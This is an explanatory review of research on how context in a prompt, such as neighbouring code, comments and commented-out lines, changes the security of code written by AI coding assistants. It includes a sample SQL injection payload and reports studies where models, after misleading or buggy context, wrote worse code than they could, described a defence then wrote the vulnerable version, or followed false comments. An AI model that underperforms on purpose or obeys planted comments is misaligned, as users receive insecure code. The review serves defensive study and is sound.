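# How the context in a prompt changes the security of code written by AI models

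## How an assistant gets its context and how the security of its code is judged

A coding assistant is any product that uses a language model to write code. Some assistants complete the line a programmer is typing. Others, known as coding agents, search, edit and run a whole project by themselves over many steps. Both kinds write new code after reading a context, which includes the programmer's request, the open file, neighbouring files, comments and written project rules. A change in the context can make the new code more or less secure even when the request stays the same. Researchers want to know which parts of the context have this effect, how strong it is, and how it happens. They are particularly interested in whether a model treats the state of a project as a sign of how much security its owners want.

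Code is secure if hostile input cannot make it do something its owner would forbid. Code that works, meaning that it produces the right result on ordinary input, can easily be insecure, and people who use assistants mostly check whether it works.

### From repository to prompt

A language model takes a sequence of tokens (short pieces of text, often a few characters long) and computes how likely each possible next token is. The software around it picks one, appends it, and runs the model again, so everything the model writes continues the text before it. Developers train models further to answer questions instead of continuing with more questions, but the models still generate text in the same way. The system prompt (standing instructions from the maker of the product), the user's request and the project's code all reach the model as one sequence of tokens, with markers that show where each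 part came from.

An assistant has to choose what to include in the prompt, because a repository, which holds all the files of a software project, is usually too large to send whole. In *A.S.E 2.0*, Yu, Fan and colleagues (2026) built test tasks from 51 open-source projects. The median project had 86,000 lines of code, or about 1.1 million tokens, and only 6% would fit into a context window of 128,000 tokens.

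Autocomplete uses the code before and after the cursor. Simply continuing the text would use only the code before the cursor, so developers also train models to fill gaps in the middle of files using the code on both sides. Some editors add snippets from files open in other tabs, on the assumption that those files are relevant to the task.

In retrieval, the assistant searches the repository and pastes the best matches into the prompt. The methods that Yu and colleagues compared include ranking code by the words it shares with the open file, following import statements to the definitions they refer to, and having the model write a draft, then using that draft as a second search query. Developers built nearly all of these methods to get code that works. Because the search terms come from the task, the search returns code that resembles the task, and it may miss a check that would make the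 new code safe if that check is in a file that looks very different.

An agent also gets context from instruction files such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, which it loads at the start of a session and treats as guidance for the project. After that, it gathers text for itself. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) describes agents as usually having dedicated tools for reading and editing files, plus a command line on which they can run almost anything. An agent uses these to look for functions to reuse, build the program, read compiler errors and warnings, and test the result. Each tool's output is added to the context, so an agent's early searches affect what is in its context when it writes code.

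### One query, written two ways

Suppose a web shop keeps its customers in a database, and a programmer asks for a function that finds a customer by email address. Both of these lines of Python do the job:

```python
# joined query
db.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE email = '" + email + "'")

# parameterized query
db.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE email = ?", (email,))
```

For an ordinary address the two return the same row. Now an attacker types `' OR '1'='1` into the email field. The joined query becomes:

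```sql
SELECT * FROM users WHERE email = '' OR '1'='1'
```

The attacker's first quotation mark closes the text early, so the rest of the input becomes part of the command. Since `'1'='1'` is true for every row, the database returns the whole customer table. This flaw is called SQL injection because the query is written in SQL. The parameterized query sends the command and the value separately, so the database looks for a customer whose address is that exact string and finds none.

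Security specialists classify such flaws with the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public numbered list of flaw types maintained by the American non-profit MITRE. SQL injection, for example, is CWE-89. CVE numbers, also common in this literature, identify individual known vulnerabilities in particular products. In *SoK*, a survey of research on secure code generation, Patir, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out that a CWE label describes what failed after the fact, whereas a rule such as "use parameterized queries" is an instruction a programmer can follow. A single rule, such as checking input, can guard against many CWEs, and avoiding a single CWE may take several rules.

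The results depend heavily on the type of flaw. Vonk (2026), in *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy*, reviewed the October 2026 figures from Veracode, a company that sells code scanners. Models avoided SQL injection in 83.7% of the tasks where it was a risk and weak cryptography in 87.4%. They avoided cross-site scripting, where a web page runs a stranger's text as if it were the site's own code, in 18%. They avoided log injection, where unfiltered input ends up in a log file, in 12.6%. Vonk attributes the log injection result to the lack of a safe function to call, which means the writer has to follow the data through the whole application.

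SQL injection is a slightly awkward running example because models mostly avoid it without help, which leaves much more room to show a context's harm than its benefit. Any model can still write the joined version, though. Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) attributes this to public code, where it says joined queries far outnumber parameterized ones, but it gives no count.

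### Three ways of judging the output

Static analysis searches code for known flaw patterns without running it. A typical tool traces a value from where it enters the program, such as a web form, to where it could do damage, such as a database call, and warns if nothing along the way makes the value safe. The method takes little enough effort to run on almost any code, and Veracode has used it to test code from more than 150 models. The company's test has 80 tasks, five for each combination of four languages and four types of flaw. Each task asks the model to complete a function from a comment that describes what it should do without mentioning security, and Veracode's own scanner checks the result.

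A scanner finds only the flaws its rules describe. Patir and colleagues note that coverage varies by language and framework, and that code that passes a scan can still contain a flaw that an attacker could use. For example, in *Security of LLM-generated Code*, Morkonda, Selim and Assal (2026) gave 81 Python requests to seven older assistants and scanned the answers with CodeQL, GitHub's analysis tool. CodeQL found no instances of six of the twelve types of flaw they were looking for, including SQL injection.

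Morkonda and colleagues then passed those six types to GPT-4o, which acted as judge. They told it that it was an expert in CWEs, asked it to report only what it was confident about, and had it give a line number and an explanation for each finding. A model judge can look for flaws that no scanner has rules for, but Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) warn in *Last Secure Code Benchmark* that it can also be fooled. GPT-4o was also one of the seven systems under test, so it judged some of its own code. In studies of context, the cue being tested may also sway the judge. If the code contains a comment claiming that the input is already clean, the judge reads that comment too, and its verdict may change even though the code is as unsafe as before.

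The most demanding method runs the program. Functional tests feed it ordinary input and check the results. Testers then run a proof-of-concept exploit, an input prepared to show that a flaw is real by triggering it. Yu and colleagues sort attempts into four outcomes: the code fails to build, it fails a functional test, it passes every test but the exploit succeeds, or it passes every test and resists the exploit. Code with the third outcome is "correct but exploitable", as the joined query is. The secure pass rate is the share of attempts that pass every test and resist the exploit.

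Security has to be measured alongside functional tests, because code that does nothing can pass as secure. For example, a customer search that always returns an empty list doesn't leak any customer data. An attempt that implements nothing passes every security test in the benchmark of Wu and colleagues, so they don't count security alone as success. Static analysis has the same weakness, since an empty function contains no bad patterns. Yu and colleagues wrote a version of each of their 145 tasks that refuses every request, to make sure that their functional tests would reject it, and they had to strengthen the tests for six tasks.

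Security tests can also pass vulnerable code. Wu and colleagues took many of their scenarios from an existing collection and found that many of its tests inspected the source text, so adding the right comment was sometimes enough to pass. Their experts rewrote the tests to attack the running program. To check the new tests, they submitted vulnerable code with the lines of the real fix pasted in as comments, and required every security test to fail it.

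An exploit tests only one way of attacking the code. For 40 tasks, Yu and colleagues wrote three variants of the original attack, and the variants succeeded against 7.3% of the solutions that had withstood the original. The method is also laborious, which narrows the range of flaws it covers. The same group began with 1,236 vulnerability records and ended with 144, after excluding fixes that touched more than ten files, old versions that would no longer build, and attacks that could not be reproduced. The choice of method also affects the results. Static analysis and exploits disagreed more than a third of the time on working code from the same models.

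Estimates of how often AI models write secure code in late 2026 range from about one attempt in eight to nearly three in four. The highest come from Veracode (2026), which sells scanners and runs its own tests. In October it announced an average of 62%, with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol tied for first at 73%. Vonk could not reconcile that average with the lower figures by flaw and by language in the same publication. Estimates are much lower when the code must also work. *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports on Ilya Kabanov's study of four models, which Checkmarx, another security company, paid for. In that study, 83% to 95% of answers worked, but only 24% to 36% both worked and avoided the intended flaw. One of Kabanov's two sets of tasks came from *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), where the older Claude 4 Sonnet had scored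 11.8%. Wu and colleagues, most of them at Alibaba, tested six agents, including one running Alibaba's own Qwen3.8-Max, on 450 tasks. The agents produced working code for 73.6% to 91.3% of the tasks, but the best, Claude Fable 5, produced code that was both working and secure for only 25.1%. Yu and colleagues, at Tencent and several universities, measured 12.6% for six models that saw only the file they were editing. Wu's and Yu's groups built their tasks from known vulnerabilities, and Wu's group deliberately favoured difficult ones, so their figures describe hard cases more than everyday programming.

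### Five accounts of how context could matter

Models often write insecure code even when they know the rules. Patir and colleagues asked current models more than 6,000 questions about secure coding. The models scored far above chance but often failed to apply the same principles in code. Lagonsin reports that in several cases Kabanov audited, a model described the exact defence in its planning notes and then wrote the vulnerable version. A model that can explain parameterized queries may still build a query by joining strings, and the surrounding text could influence which kind it writes in at least five ways.

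The simplest explanation is that the model copies existing code. Code is repetitive, so if a file has three queries built by joining strings, the fourth will most likely be built the same way. Existing code that does a similar job without the needed protection is called an insecure exemplar. If the model is copying, an insecure exemplar should lead it to repeat the same flaw but not to add others. For example, queries built by joining strings should lead to more such queries, but not to a missing permission check. The effect should grow with the resemblance between the old code and the new, and secure code nearby should help in the same way. A comment above the exemplar saying that the team plans to replace it should make little difference.

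Context can also supply facts. For example, a project may allow only billing staff to see the customer table and enforce that rule with a function somewhere in the repository. Existing code that enforces a security rule is a safeguard, and a model that has never seen this function cannot call it. If context helps by supplying facts, revealing a safeguard should improve security and hiding it should reduce security, mostly where the rule is specific to the project. This explanation predicts almost no effect in the running example, since parameterized queries are common knowledge, but it could apply to many other tasks. Yu and colleagues asked experts whether the security requirement in each of 145 tasks could be worked out from the available text. The request and the open file were enough in 38 tasks, code from the rest of the repository was also needed in 99, and even that was not enough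 in the other 8.

A third explanation is that the model infers what the user wants. A contractor who joins a project that has no tests, has a password in the source code and is labeled a weekend demo in the README will probably conclude that the owner wants something quick. If a model does something similar, one kind of carelessness in the context should lead to other kinds in its code, so an exposed password should make the model more likely to build a query by joining strings, even if there is no other query to copy. The same sloppy code should do less harm if the team has noted that it is being replaced, because the note changes what the code implies about the user's wishes. A plain statement that the new code must be safe should largely cancel the effect.

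Words in the prompt can also shift the output by association, without giving the model any information about the project or its owner. Encryption code from an unrelated program might lead the model to write the next function more carefully because careful code often appears near such words. An effect of this kind should persist even when a note says that the text is irrelevant. It should also depend on the topic rather than the message, so "security matters here" and "security does not matter here" should shift the output in the same direction. If the model is instead inferring what the user wants, they should shift it in opposite directions.

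Finally, models are trained to follow instructions, and they may obey any text phrased as an order, wherever it appears in the prompt. An experiment can test this by varying the grammar of a comment. If this is right, "Build queries by joining strings" should have more effect than "queries in this file join strings", although both describe the same convention. The order should work even in a project whose existing queries are all parameterized, and it should not matter much who wrote it.

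Yu and colleagues proposed four possible mechanisms before running their experiments. Imitation corresponds to copying, and priming to association. Exposure means that the context supplies missing facts, and dilution is the reverse, where irrelevant code buries a safeguard. Their list does not include inferred wishes or text that the model obeys as an order.

Of the five, only inference about what the user wants should be called an "implicit instruction", meaning a cue that nobody phrased as a request but that the model treats as showing what is wanted. Copying and association don't require any notion of what someone wants. A hidden safeguard is a missing fact. An order in a comment is an explicit instruction, though its author may not have had the right to give it. The remedies therefore differ. A team would clean up or hide its old code to prevent copying, but it might prevent a mistaken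 inference just by saying how much safety it wants.

Copying and inference are the hardest pair to separate, because one joined query in the open file is both a pattern to repeat and a hint about the owner's standards. If experimenters insert such a query and count the joined queries that follow, the result will be the same under either account. To tell the two apart, they have to keep the inserted code identical while changing what it implies about the owner, or show the model a kind of carelessness that it could not copy into the new function.

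## Experiments that change the code around a single completion

The first experiments on context used autocomplete. Researchers took one unfinished function, changed the text around the cursor, and counted how often the assistant filled the gap with flawed code. Some of their results are relevant to the distinction between copying and inference, though the experiments were not designed to separate the two.

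### One SQL task in seventeen versions

In August 2021 GitHub Copilot was a preview release that suggested code as a programmer typed. Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues (2021), in *Asleep at the Keyboard?*, gave it 89 unfinished programs, and about 40% of the 1,689 completions contained the flaw they were looking for. That rate is for a model that is now five years old. In one part of the study, they kept the task the same and varied the context around it.

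The task was to complete a function in a small Python web application. A comment asked for code that removes an email address from all subscriptions in the database and returns the number removed. The researchers chose SQL injection because there is little room for argument about whether a query is vulnerable to it. They made 16 copies of the file, each with a single change, and requested 25 suggestions for each version. After discarding duplicates and code that would not parse, they checked the rest with CodeQL. They did not test whether the code worked.

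| Type of change | Change to the file | Vulnerable suggestions | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | None | 6 of 25 | 24% |
| File metadata and style | Author given as Andrey Petrov, who wrote a very popular Python library | 4 of 25 | 16% |
| | Author given as Hammond Pearce, who led the study | 11 of 24 | 46% |
| | Tabs in place of spaces | 9 of 25 | 36% |
| | Misspelled words in comments and function names | 13 of 23 | 57% |
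| Comments | Request reworded | 10 of 25 | 40% |
| | One verb swapped ("delete" and "remove") | 9 of 25 | 36% |
| | Note added: "fixed" | 9 of 25 | 36% |
| | Note added: "fixed sql injection vulnerability" | 12 of 25 | 48% |
| | "In a secure manner" added to the request | 10 of 25 | 40% |
| | Request removed | 13 of 25 | 52% |
| | Request moved inside the function | 6 of 25 | 24% |
| Code | Database login read from environment variables, no longer written in the file | 8 of 25 | 32% |
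| | Safe database function added above | 0 of 18 | 0% |
| | Vulnerable database function added above | 17 of 18 | 94% |
| | Different database library (postgres) | 6 of 24 | 25% |
| | Different database library (sqlite3) | 9 of 25 | 36% |

The neighbouring query had by far the largest effect. Copilot produced no vulnerable suggestions when the database function above the cursor was safe, and only one safe suggestion when that function was vulnerable. Its confidence scores rose in both cases. Pearce and colleagues proposed that the SQL already in a codebase is the strongest predictor of whether new SQL will be open to injection.

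The smaller differences are harder to interpret. Thirteen of the 16 changes raised the rate of vulnerable suggestions, including the switch from spaces to tabs. It seems more likely that the control's rate was low by chance than that almost any change made Copilot less careful. Across the 14 altered versions without an extra database function, 37% of suggestions were vulnerable. The control was also a shortened version of another scenario in the study, where 8 of 12 suggestions were vulnerable. In the later journal version of *Asleep at the Keyboard?*, the researchers acknowledge that they may have had too few samples per scenario to draw statistical conclusions. Against a baseline of 37%, most of the effects of author names, notes and rewordings disappear, but the effects of the two neighbouring functions remain very large.

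Small changes of wording sometimes affected Copilot's top-ranked suggestion, the one a hurried programmer is most likely to accept. That suggestion was safe in the control but vulnerable when the researchers reworded the request, swapped the verb or added the note "fixed".

Two rows of the table bear on whether Copilot was inferring what the owner wanted. Misspelled words produced the second-highest rate of vulnerable suggestions, behind the vulnerable neighbour, even though a model can't copy that kind of carelessness into a query. This would happen if Copilot took sloppy text as a sign of low standards, but also if it merely associated bad spelling with bad code. The rate also comes from only 23 suggestions, and removing the comment altogether had nearly as large an effect.

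The other row points the opposite way. When the database login was moved out of the file, the vulnerability rate went from 24% to 32%, which is well within the noise. The control file had the login in plain text, with "root" as both user name and password. If the exposed password had made Copilot more likely to write insecure code, moving it should have lowered the rate. Pearce and colleagues had theorized a similar effect from another scenario, reasoning that good practice tends to appear alongside other good practice. Asking for the function "in a secure manner" did not help either.

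In *Assessing the Security of GitHub Copilot's Generated Code*, Majdinasab, Bishop and colleagues (2023) used a newer version of Copilot to rerun the Python scenarios that Pearce and colleagues had used to cover a range of weaknesses. The share of vulnerable suggestions fell from 36.5% to 27.3%. GitHub had meanwhile added a system to block common insecure patterns, including SQL injection, with mixed results. Vulnerable suggestions fell from 8 of 12 to 0 of 16 in the scenario on which Pearce and colleagues based their control, but rose from 12 of 25 to 19 of 27 in another SQL scenario. The replication left out the prompt variants, so it did not test the effect of a neighbouring query. Pearce and colleagues' evidence on that effect was 36 suggestions from one assistant on one task.

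### Buggy examples and buggy beginnings

A month before Pearce's experiment, OpenAI published a related one on Codex, the family of models from which Copilot descended. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) tested whether Codex would write worse code after reading bad code, even when it could do better. They measured bugs rather than security flaws, counting a completion as correct if it passed the functional tests.

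The researchers used 158 short programming problems, each with a description, a correct solution and tests. For 30 of them, they also wrote a solution with a subtle bug that gave a wrong answer without causing an error. One buggy solution was supposed to list the planets between two others, but returned nothing if the outer planet came first. Before each problem that Codex had to solve, the researchers placed solved examples of three other problems from these 30, either all correct or all buggy. A third condition had no examples. In some prompts, they added a comment telling Codex to write correct code even if the previous code contained bugs.

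Codex did worse after the buggy examples than after the correct ones, and the gap grew with the size of the model. The instruction to write correct code helped a little. *Inverse Scaling* (2023), a study of tasks on which larger models do worse, adds that larger Codex models still wrote more correct code than smaller ones after buggy examples, but the improvement was smaller than after correct examples. It explains the trend by the training data, in which buggy code tends to precede more buggy code, so a model that gets better at predicting this data also gets better at predicting bugs that follow other bugs.

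Chen and colleagues called this misalignment, meaning that a model can do what the user wants but does something else. Their argument requires that the model can write the better code, which Codex did when its prompt contained good examples, and that it can detect when the user wants good code. For the second requirement, they assumed that a little extra training would teach Codex to recognise the instruction to write correct code. They also considered whether buggy code was so unfamiliar that it made the model perform worse, in which case Codex would be fragile rather than misaligned. They thought this unlikely to matter much because public code is full of similar bugs. That seems right to me, but the second requirement has not been tested.

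The result matters for the theory because the bugs in the prompt were in solutions to other problems, and Codex could not simply copy a faulty line about planets into a function about prime numbers. Codex seems instead to have continued a document of a certain quality. It may have inferred something about the author, or bad code may have made more bad code likely by association. If Codex was inferring something about the author, a plain request for correct code should have removed most of the effect, and it did not. But that is a weak test on Codex, because OpenAI had trained it to continue code from GitHub and the request was just another comment in a Python file. Chen and colleagues expected insecure code to lead to more insecure code in the same way. In their own security test, they asked Codex to set up encryption, and it often chose clearly insecure settings, but they did not vary the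 surrounding code.

A bug in the function that the model is completing poses a different problem. Dinh, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs*, took correct solutions to programming problems, reversed one operator, and cut the solution off somewhere after the change. They call the altered operator a potential bug, because whether it does any harm depends on what follows. One of their problems asks whether a bank balance ever falls below zero:

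```python
balance = 0
for op in operations:
    balance -= op    # the original has +=
    # the model continues from here
```

The obvious next line returns `True` if `balance < 0`, which is wrong because the sign is reversed. A model that accounted for the reversal could still get the right answer by writing `balance > 0`.

The four models tested, with 350 million to 6 billion parameters, passed 41% to 55% of the time when they continued the original code, but only 0.5% to 3.1% of the time when they continued the altered code. On a second set, built from real submissions to coding contests, pass rates fell from 24–38% to 1–4%. In both sets, the models did better with the partial code removed than with the altered code. On the reversed-operator problems, for example, removing it raised pass rates to 4–9%.

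These are the most dramatic numbers in this literature, but they are easy to overinterpret. The planted bug stays in the finished program unless the model works around it, so a model can write a sensible continuation and still fail. When Dinh and colleagues ran an automatic repair tool over the finished programs, pass rates recovered to between 23% and 25%, which suggests that in many cases the reversed operator was the only thing wrong. The experiment is therefore mainly evidence that these models did not notice or compensate for a mistake in the existing code, and weaker evidence about whether one mistake leads to others. A similar situation arises in security when a programmer has already joined an email address into a query string and the assistant only has to send the query to the database, because the assistant would have to undo what the programmer wrote to make the code safe.

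*LLMs are Bug Replicators* (2025) extends the work to seven models, including GPT-4 and GPT-4o, completing code where programmers had previously made mistakes. The models produced correct and buggy completions about equally often, and 44% of their bugs were identical to the historical ones. GPT-4 got 12% of these completions right, compared with 30% on ordinary code. The identical bugs could come from the surrounding code, if it leads people and models to make the same mistake, or from training, if the models had seen the old version of the project.

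### Recreating a human mistake

In *Is GitHub's Copilot as Bad as Humans at Introducing Vulnerabilities in Code?*, Asare, Nagappan and Asokan (2022) tested whether Copilot would repeat programmers' security mistakes. They used 153 vulnerabilities from a public collection of flaws in C and C++ projects, each recorded with the change that later fixed it. They deleted the faulty lines and everything below them from each vulnerable file. If the flaw was a missing check, they cut the file where the check belonged. The prompt therefore contained roughly the code the programmer had just before making the mistake, and the researchers kept Copilot's first suggestion.

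Copilot repeated the old flaw in 51 cases (33%) and wrote the fix in 39 (25%). In the other 63 it wrote something else, and nobody assessed whether that code was secure. The researchers first looked for exact matches, then had three graduate students judge whether the remaining suggestions were close to the old flaw or the fix, without telling them which was which. Results varied with the type of flaw. Where the original programmer had failed to validate input, all the matches were with the flawed code.

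Asare and colleagues concluded that Copilot is not as bad as human developers. The comparison favors Copilot, because they chose only cases in which a human had already introduced a vulnerability. Anyone, including the original programmers, would probably avoid some of the 153 mistakes on a second attempt. A fair comparison would also need cases in which the programmer wrote secure code, to see how often Copilot introduced a flaw.

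The experiment also did not vary the context, so it shows how Copilot behaved in files where a person had written vulnerable code, but not which parts of those files affected its behavior. Training could also explain the results, since many suggestions matched the project's real code exactly. Copilot wrote the fix in 41% of cases from 2019 and 16% from 2017, while the rate at which it repeated the flaw hardly changed. The researchers found no definitive evidence of memorization, but they could not inspect the training data to rule it out.

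In this study, Copilot received only the text above the cursor. Some newer tools predict the programmer's next edit using the recent edit history, and Lyu and colleagues have examined the security of these suggestions. With edit history, the prompt may still contain a check that the programmer has just deleted from the file. The model could restore the check, as if the deletion were a mistake, or make similar deletions in the rest of the file.

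### Patched examples that did not help

The strongest evidence against all this comes from *SoK: Understanding (New) Security Issues Across AI4Code Use Cases*, a December 2025 review of AI-for-code security by Qilong Wu, Li and colleagues. The researchers took 200 vulnerable functions, covering 75 CWE types, and their patched versions from the same collection that Asare and colleagues had used. They showed a model one version or the other and asked it to write a new function. They then asked a language model, in a separate prompt, whether the new function had the flaw in question.

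The vulnerable examples led to only slightly more flaws than the patched ones. Across six models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the judge found the flaw in an average of 48.7% of functions written after a vulnerable example and 45.4% of those written after a patched one. The gap ranged from 1 to 5.5 percentage points and was not statistically significant for any single model. Qilong Wu and colleagues concluded that current models do not pick up vulnerabilities from a single example, and that secure examples do not protect them either.

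A neighbouring function made almost all the difference in Pearce's 2021 experiment and almost none in the 2025 review. The review's result deserves more weight than its place in a long survey might suggest, because it used real flaws of many types, with real fixes, on much newer models. Pearce's test of neighbouring functions covered one type of flaw, one assistant and 36 suggestions. That leaves the question of why the two results differ so much.

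The difference in what the models had to write may be part of the answer, though results from the review's other prompts count against this. Pearce's Copilot was given a database function and then wrote another. The review's main prompt asked the model to solve a different problem in a different domain without copying the example's exact logic, and copying should be weakest under those conditions. But the researchers also tried three other prompts, including one that asked for related functionality and one that asked for exactly the same patterns as the example, including its approach to validating input. They report consistent results across all the prompts. If the main prompt had suppressed a large copying effect, the prompt that asked for the same patterns should have revealed it.

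A better explanation is that the two versions of each example differed so little. A model can pick up the habit of joining strings into a query from a single line, but many flaws in C are omissions. In one case that Asare and colleagues print from the same collection, the unpatched function checks that one attribute is present, and the patch adds a check for a second. The unpatched function still looks competent, so it contains no bad pattern for a model to copy and no sign that the owner doesn't care about security.

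The judging may also have hidden differences. If a judge flags 65% of flawed functions and 40% of sound ones, a real gap of 12 percentage points between two sets of functions in the share that are flawed would shrink to 3 points in its verdicts. Such error rates are plausible. In another experiment in the same review, the six models tried to tell vulnerable functions from sound ones and scored 0.61 to 0.66 on a scale where guessing would yield about 0.5. The judge in the context experiment had an easier task because its prompt named the flaw to look for. Still, for several types of flaw the verdict was positive every time, so the verdicts could not show any effect of the choice of example.

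A moderate effect is also possible. With 200 functions in each group, chance can produce a gap of nearly ten points for a single model, so the test could not have detected a real difference of five. All six models showed a difference in the same direction, but they shared the same 200 examples, so their results are not independent. The researchers also compared the outputs example by example. On average, a model's function had the flaw only after the vulnerable version in 47.8 cases and only after the patched version in 31.2. They call this symmetry, but the difference is almost 17 functions in 200, or about 8 points, which doesn't match the 3 points in their own table of rates.

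The experiment also had no group without an example, so the finding that patched code did not help means only that it did no better than vulnerable code. Both kinds of example could have improved or worsened the output compared with a prompt that had no example.

The review therefore rules out an effect as large as the one Pearce found, at least for a single C function with a subtle flaw. A current model that reads such a function does not fill unrelated code with the same mistake. The result is much weaker evidence about a file full of queries built by joining strings, where the model has to write one more. Newer models may also resist that kind of example better than Copilot did in 2021, but the two studies differ in too many ways to show it. Giving current models Pearce's safe and vulnerable surrounding code, and testing their completions with an exploit instead of a judge, would be a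 fairly inexpensive way to find out.

### Edits that leave behaviour unchanged

Pearce's experiments with tabs and misspellings raised the possibility that surrounding code with no flaw in it could still make the next function less secure. *XOXO*, a 2026 paper from the ACL computational linguistics conference, shows a similar effect, in which edits that don't change what the surrounding code does can still change how secure the model's output is.

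The edits add no flaw for the model to copy, so copying cannot explain such a result. Lost information might explain some of it. Renaming a function from `escape_html` to something meaningless, for example, removes a clue to its purpose without changing how the program runs. A scanner searching the context for vulnerable code would find nothing wrong before or after the change.

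## Experiments with comments and commented-out code

Comments never run, so editing one leaves a program's behaviour exactly as it was. A coding assistant reads them all the same, and programmers put very different things in them. The customer search from the running example might have these lines above the cursor:

```python
# db.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE email = '" + email + "'")
# Finds a customer by email. Called from the public search page.
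# TODO: use parameterized queries throughout this file.
```

The database call is old code that somebody has commented out. The sentence below it describes the function, and the TODO is an instruction for whoever works on the file next.

A model could copy the pattern of the disabled query. It could also get the table and column names from it, along with a hint that someone abandoned this version. The description states that strangers control the input, which matters for security, and the TODO names the defence. But the form of a comment doesn't determine how a model uses it. A model might ignore an instruction, or treat a description as a request and build whatever it mentions.

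### Disabled code

Programmers comment out code while debugging, or to keep an old version in case they need it again. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Comment Traps*, examined 6,403 popular Python repositories and found commented-out code in 85% of them and in 13% of all Python files. When they restored some of this code and scanned it with CodeQL, 21% of the lines had defects. That figure is only a rough guide, because CodeQL also flags code that is merely hard to maintain, and because the paper reports more affected repositories than affected files, which is impossible.

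The main experiment used 1,000 files in which CodeQL had found a defect in working code. The researchers cut out the defective lines, turned them into a comment, and put the comment back near the gap, trying 11 positions from eight lines above to three lines below. GitHub Copilot or Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant, then filled the gap, and the researchers scanned the file again to check whether the original defect had returned. They tested each assistant with two models from 2024, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no other file open.

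| Defects per 1,000 completions | Copilot, GPT-4o | Copilot, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Cursor, GPT-4o | Cursor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No comment inserted | 394 | 416 | 426 | 589 |
| Defective code in a comment (average of 11 positions) | 483 | 502 | 533 | 717 |
| Same, with the second half of the code deleted | 432 | 475 | 562 | 695 |
| Same, with the full code tagged "Vulnerable" | 453 | 498 | 562 | 688 |
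| Defective code one line below the cursor | 567 | 630 | 499 | 751 |
| Same, with an instruction not to refer to it | 471 | 567 | 390 | 714 |

The defective comment raised the number of completions with the original defect in all 44 combinations of assistant, model and position. On average, their share rose by 9 to 13 percentage points. The paper's headline figure of 58.17% is the largest relative increase, from 416 defects to 658, not the share of code that was defective. Only 207 of the 1,000 original defects were security vulnerabilities, and the assistants reproduced these at lower rates than modularity defects, which had the highest rate. The experiment is therefore better evidence about code quality in general than about security.

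In one of the security cases, which involved an encrypted connection, Copilot specified a secure version of the encryption protocol when the prompt had no commented-out code. When the old code was in a comment above the cursor, Copilot left the version out, as the old code had, so the program might use an outdated one.

The controls don't quite establish that a flaw in a comment leads to a flaw in the code. Huang and colleagues found that defective commented-out code led to more defects than defect-free commented-out code from elsewhere. But the defective comments were also the very lines missing from the file, so they supplied the right library call and variable names along with the flaw. Without them, a model might have filled the gap with quite different code, in which that particular defect could not occur. The experiment lacked a comparison with the same commented-out lines after the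 flaw was repaired. Pearce and colleagues made a comparison of this sort when they put a safe query and a vulnerable one above the cursor.

In Copilot, comments below the cursor increased defects by 44% to 58% relative to the baseline, while comments above it increased them by 5% to 13%. The Cursor editor showed no such pattern with the same two models, so the difference probably comes from how each product assembles its prompt. Huang and colleagues suspect that the cause is Copilot's method for filling gaps in the middle of a file.

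Huang and colleagues also conclude that the assistants do more than copy, and reason from a fragment to a complete defect. When they deleted the second half of each commented-out snippet, defects still exceeded the baseline at every position, and in Cursor with GPT-4o the average was higher than with the full snippet.

The truncation results rule out word-for-word copying, but they are weak evidence of reasoning because they fit well with copying in the looser sense of continuing a pattern. Language models complete partial statements in any text, and half a snippet often contains enough to reproduce the flaw. In the encrypted connection, for example, the flaw was an omitted setting, so a model needed only the name of the function to repeat it. Some of the code may also have been in the models' training data. The repositories had to have a commit after December 2022, but their files could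 be much older.

The tag is more useful for distinguishing whether the models copy the code or infer what its owner wants. A programmer who finds old commented-out code labeled "Vulnerable" would conclude that the owner does not want it back. If the models drew the same conclusion, the tag should have removed most of the harm. Instead, the average count fell slightly in three of the four pairings and rose in the other. This suggests that the models used the commented-out code mainly as a pattern to copy. But a one-word tag is a terse way to express a wish, and Huang and colleagues did not try a full sentence explaining why the team had abandoned the code.

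They also tested a direct instruction not to refer to the commented-out code, which was one line below the cursor. The instruction didn't mention security. Defects fell by 5% to 22%, which they consider far too little. But those percentages are based on all defects, including the hundreds that the assistants produced with no commented-out code present, and the instruction could hardly prevent those. A better measure is the share of the added defects that it removed. By that measure, the instruction worked quite well for GPT-4o and poorly for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For GPT-4o in Copilot, the commented-out code had added 173 defects and the instruction removed 96, or just over half. For GPT-4o in Cursor, the instruction brought defects below the number produced without the commented-out code. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it removed 63 of 214 added defects in Copilot and 37 of 162 in Cursor.

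The second CodeQL scan checked only for the defect that had been in the file, so these results don't show whether commented-out vulnerable code also makes a model more likely to write other kinds of flaws. It should if the model is inferring the code owner's standards.

### Descriptions and claims about safety

Models are most likely to use comments as information when the comments are descriptions. *Talking to Itself While Coding* (2026) tested how often models' code worked when they were given ready-made comments for programming problems. Comments describing a correct solution raised the pass rate by 17.2%. Similar-looking comments describing a wrong solution left it unchanged, and comments about a different problem lowered it by 20.8%. If the models had simply built whatever the comments described, the wrong solutions should have lowered the pass rate. The models apparently benefited from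 good information and could ignore at least some bad information.

AI models are more easily misled by comments when they read existing code. *CodeCrash* (2025) describes a case in which GPT-4o had to predict a program's output. It worked through the code step by step and reached the correct result, but then gave the answer implied by false comments, which never appeared in its written reasoning.

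A false comment becomes a security problem when it describes unsafe code as secure. In *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?*, Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues (2026) tested such comments on PromSec, a system that uses GPT-3.5 Turbo to repair vulnerable programs and keeps revising its prompt until a scanner finds no more flaws. In one example, the program built an SQL query by joining strings, and the comment above it described the code as secure. Other comments pointed out the vulnerabilities.

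Comments vouching for the code and comments exposing its flaws both seemed to help. Without added comments, 88% of the repaired programs passed Bandit, a security scanner for Python. The rate was 93% with the vouching comments and 94% with those exposing flaws. The association account predicts that both would help despite their opposite messages, because both are about security. But adding 200 lines of unused functions unrelated to security raised the rate to 98%.

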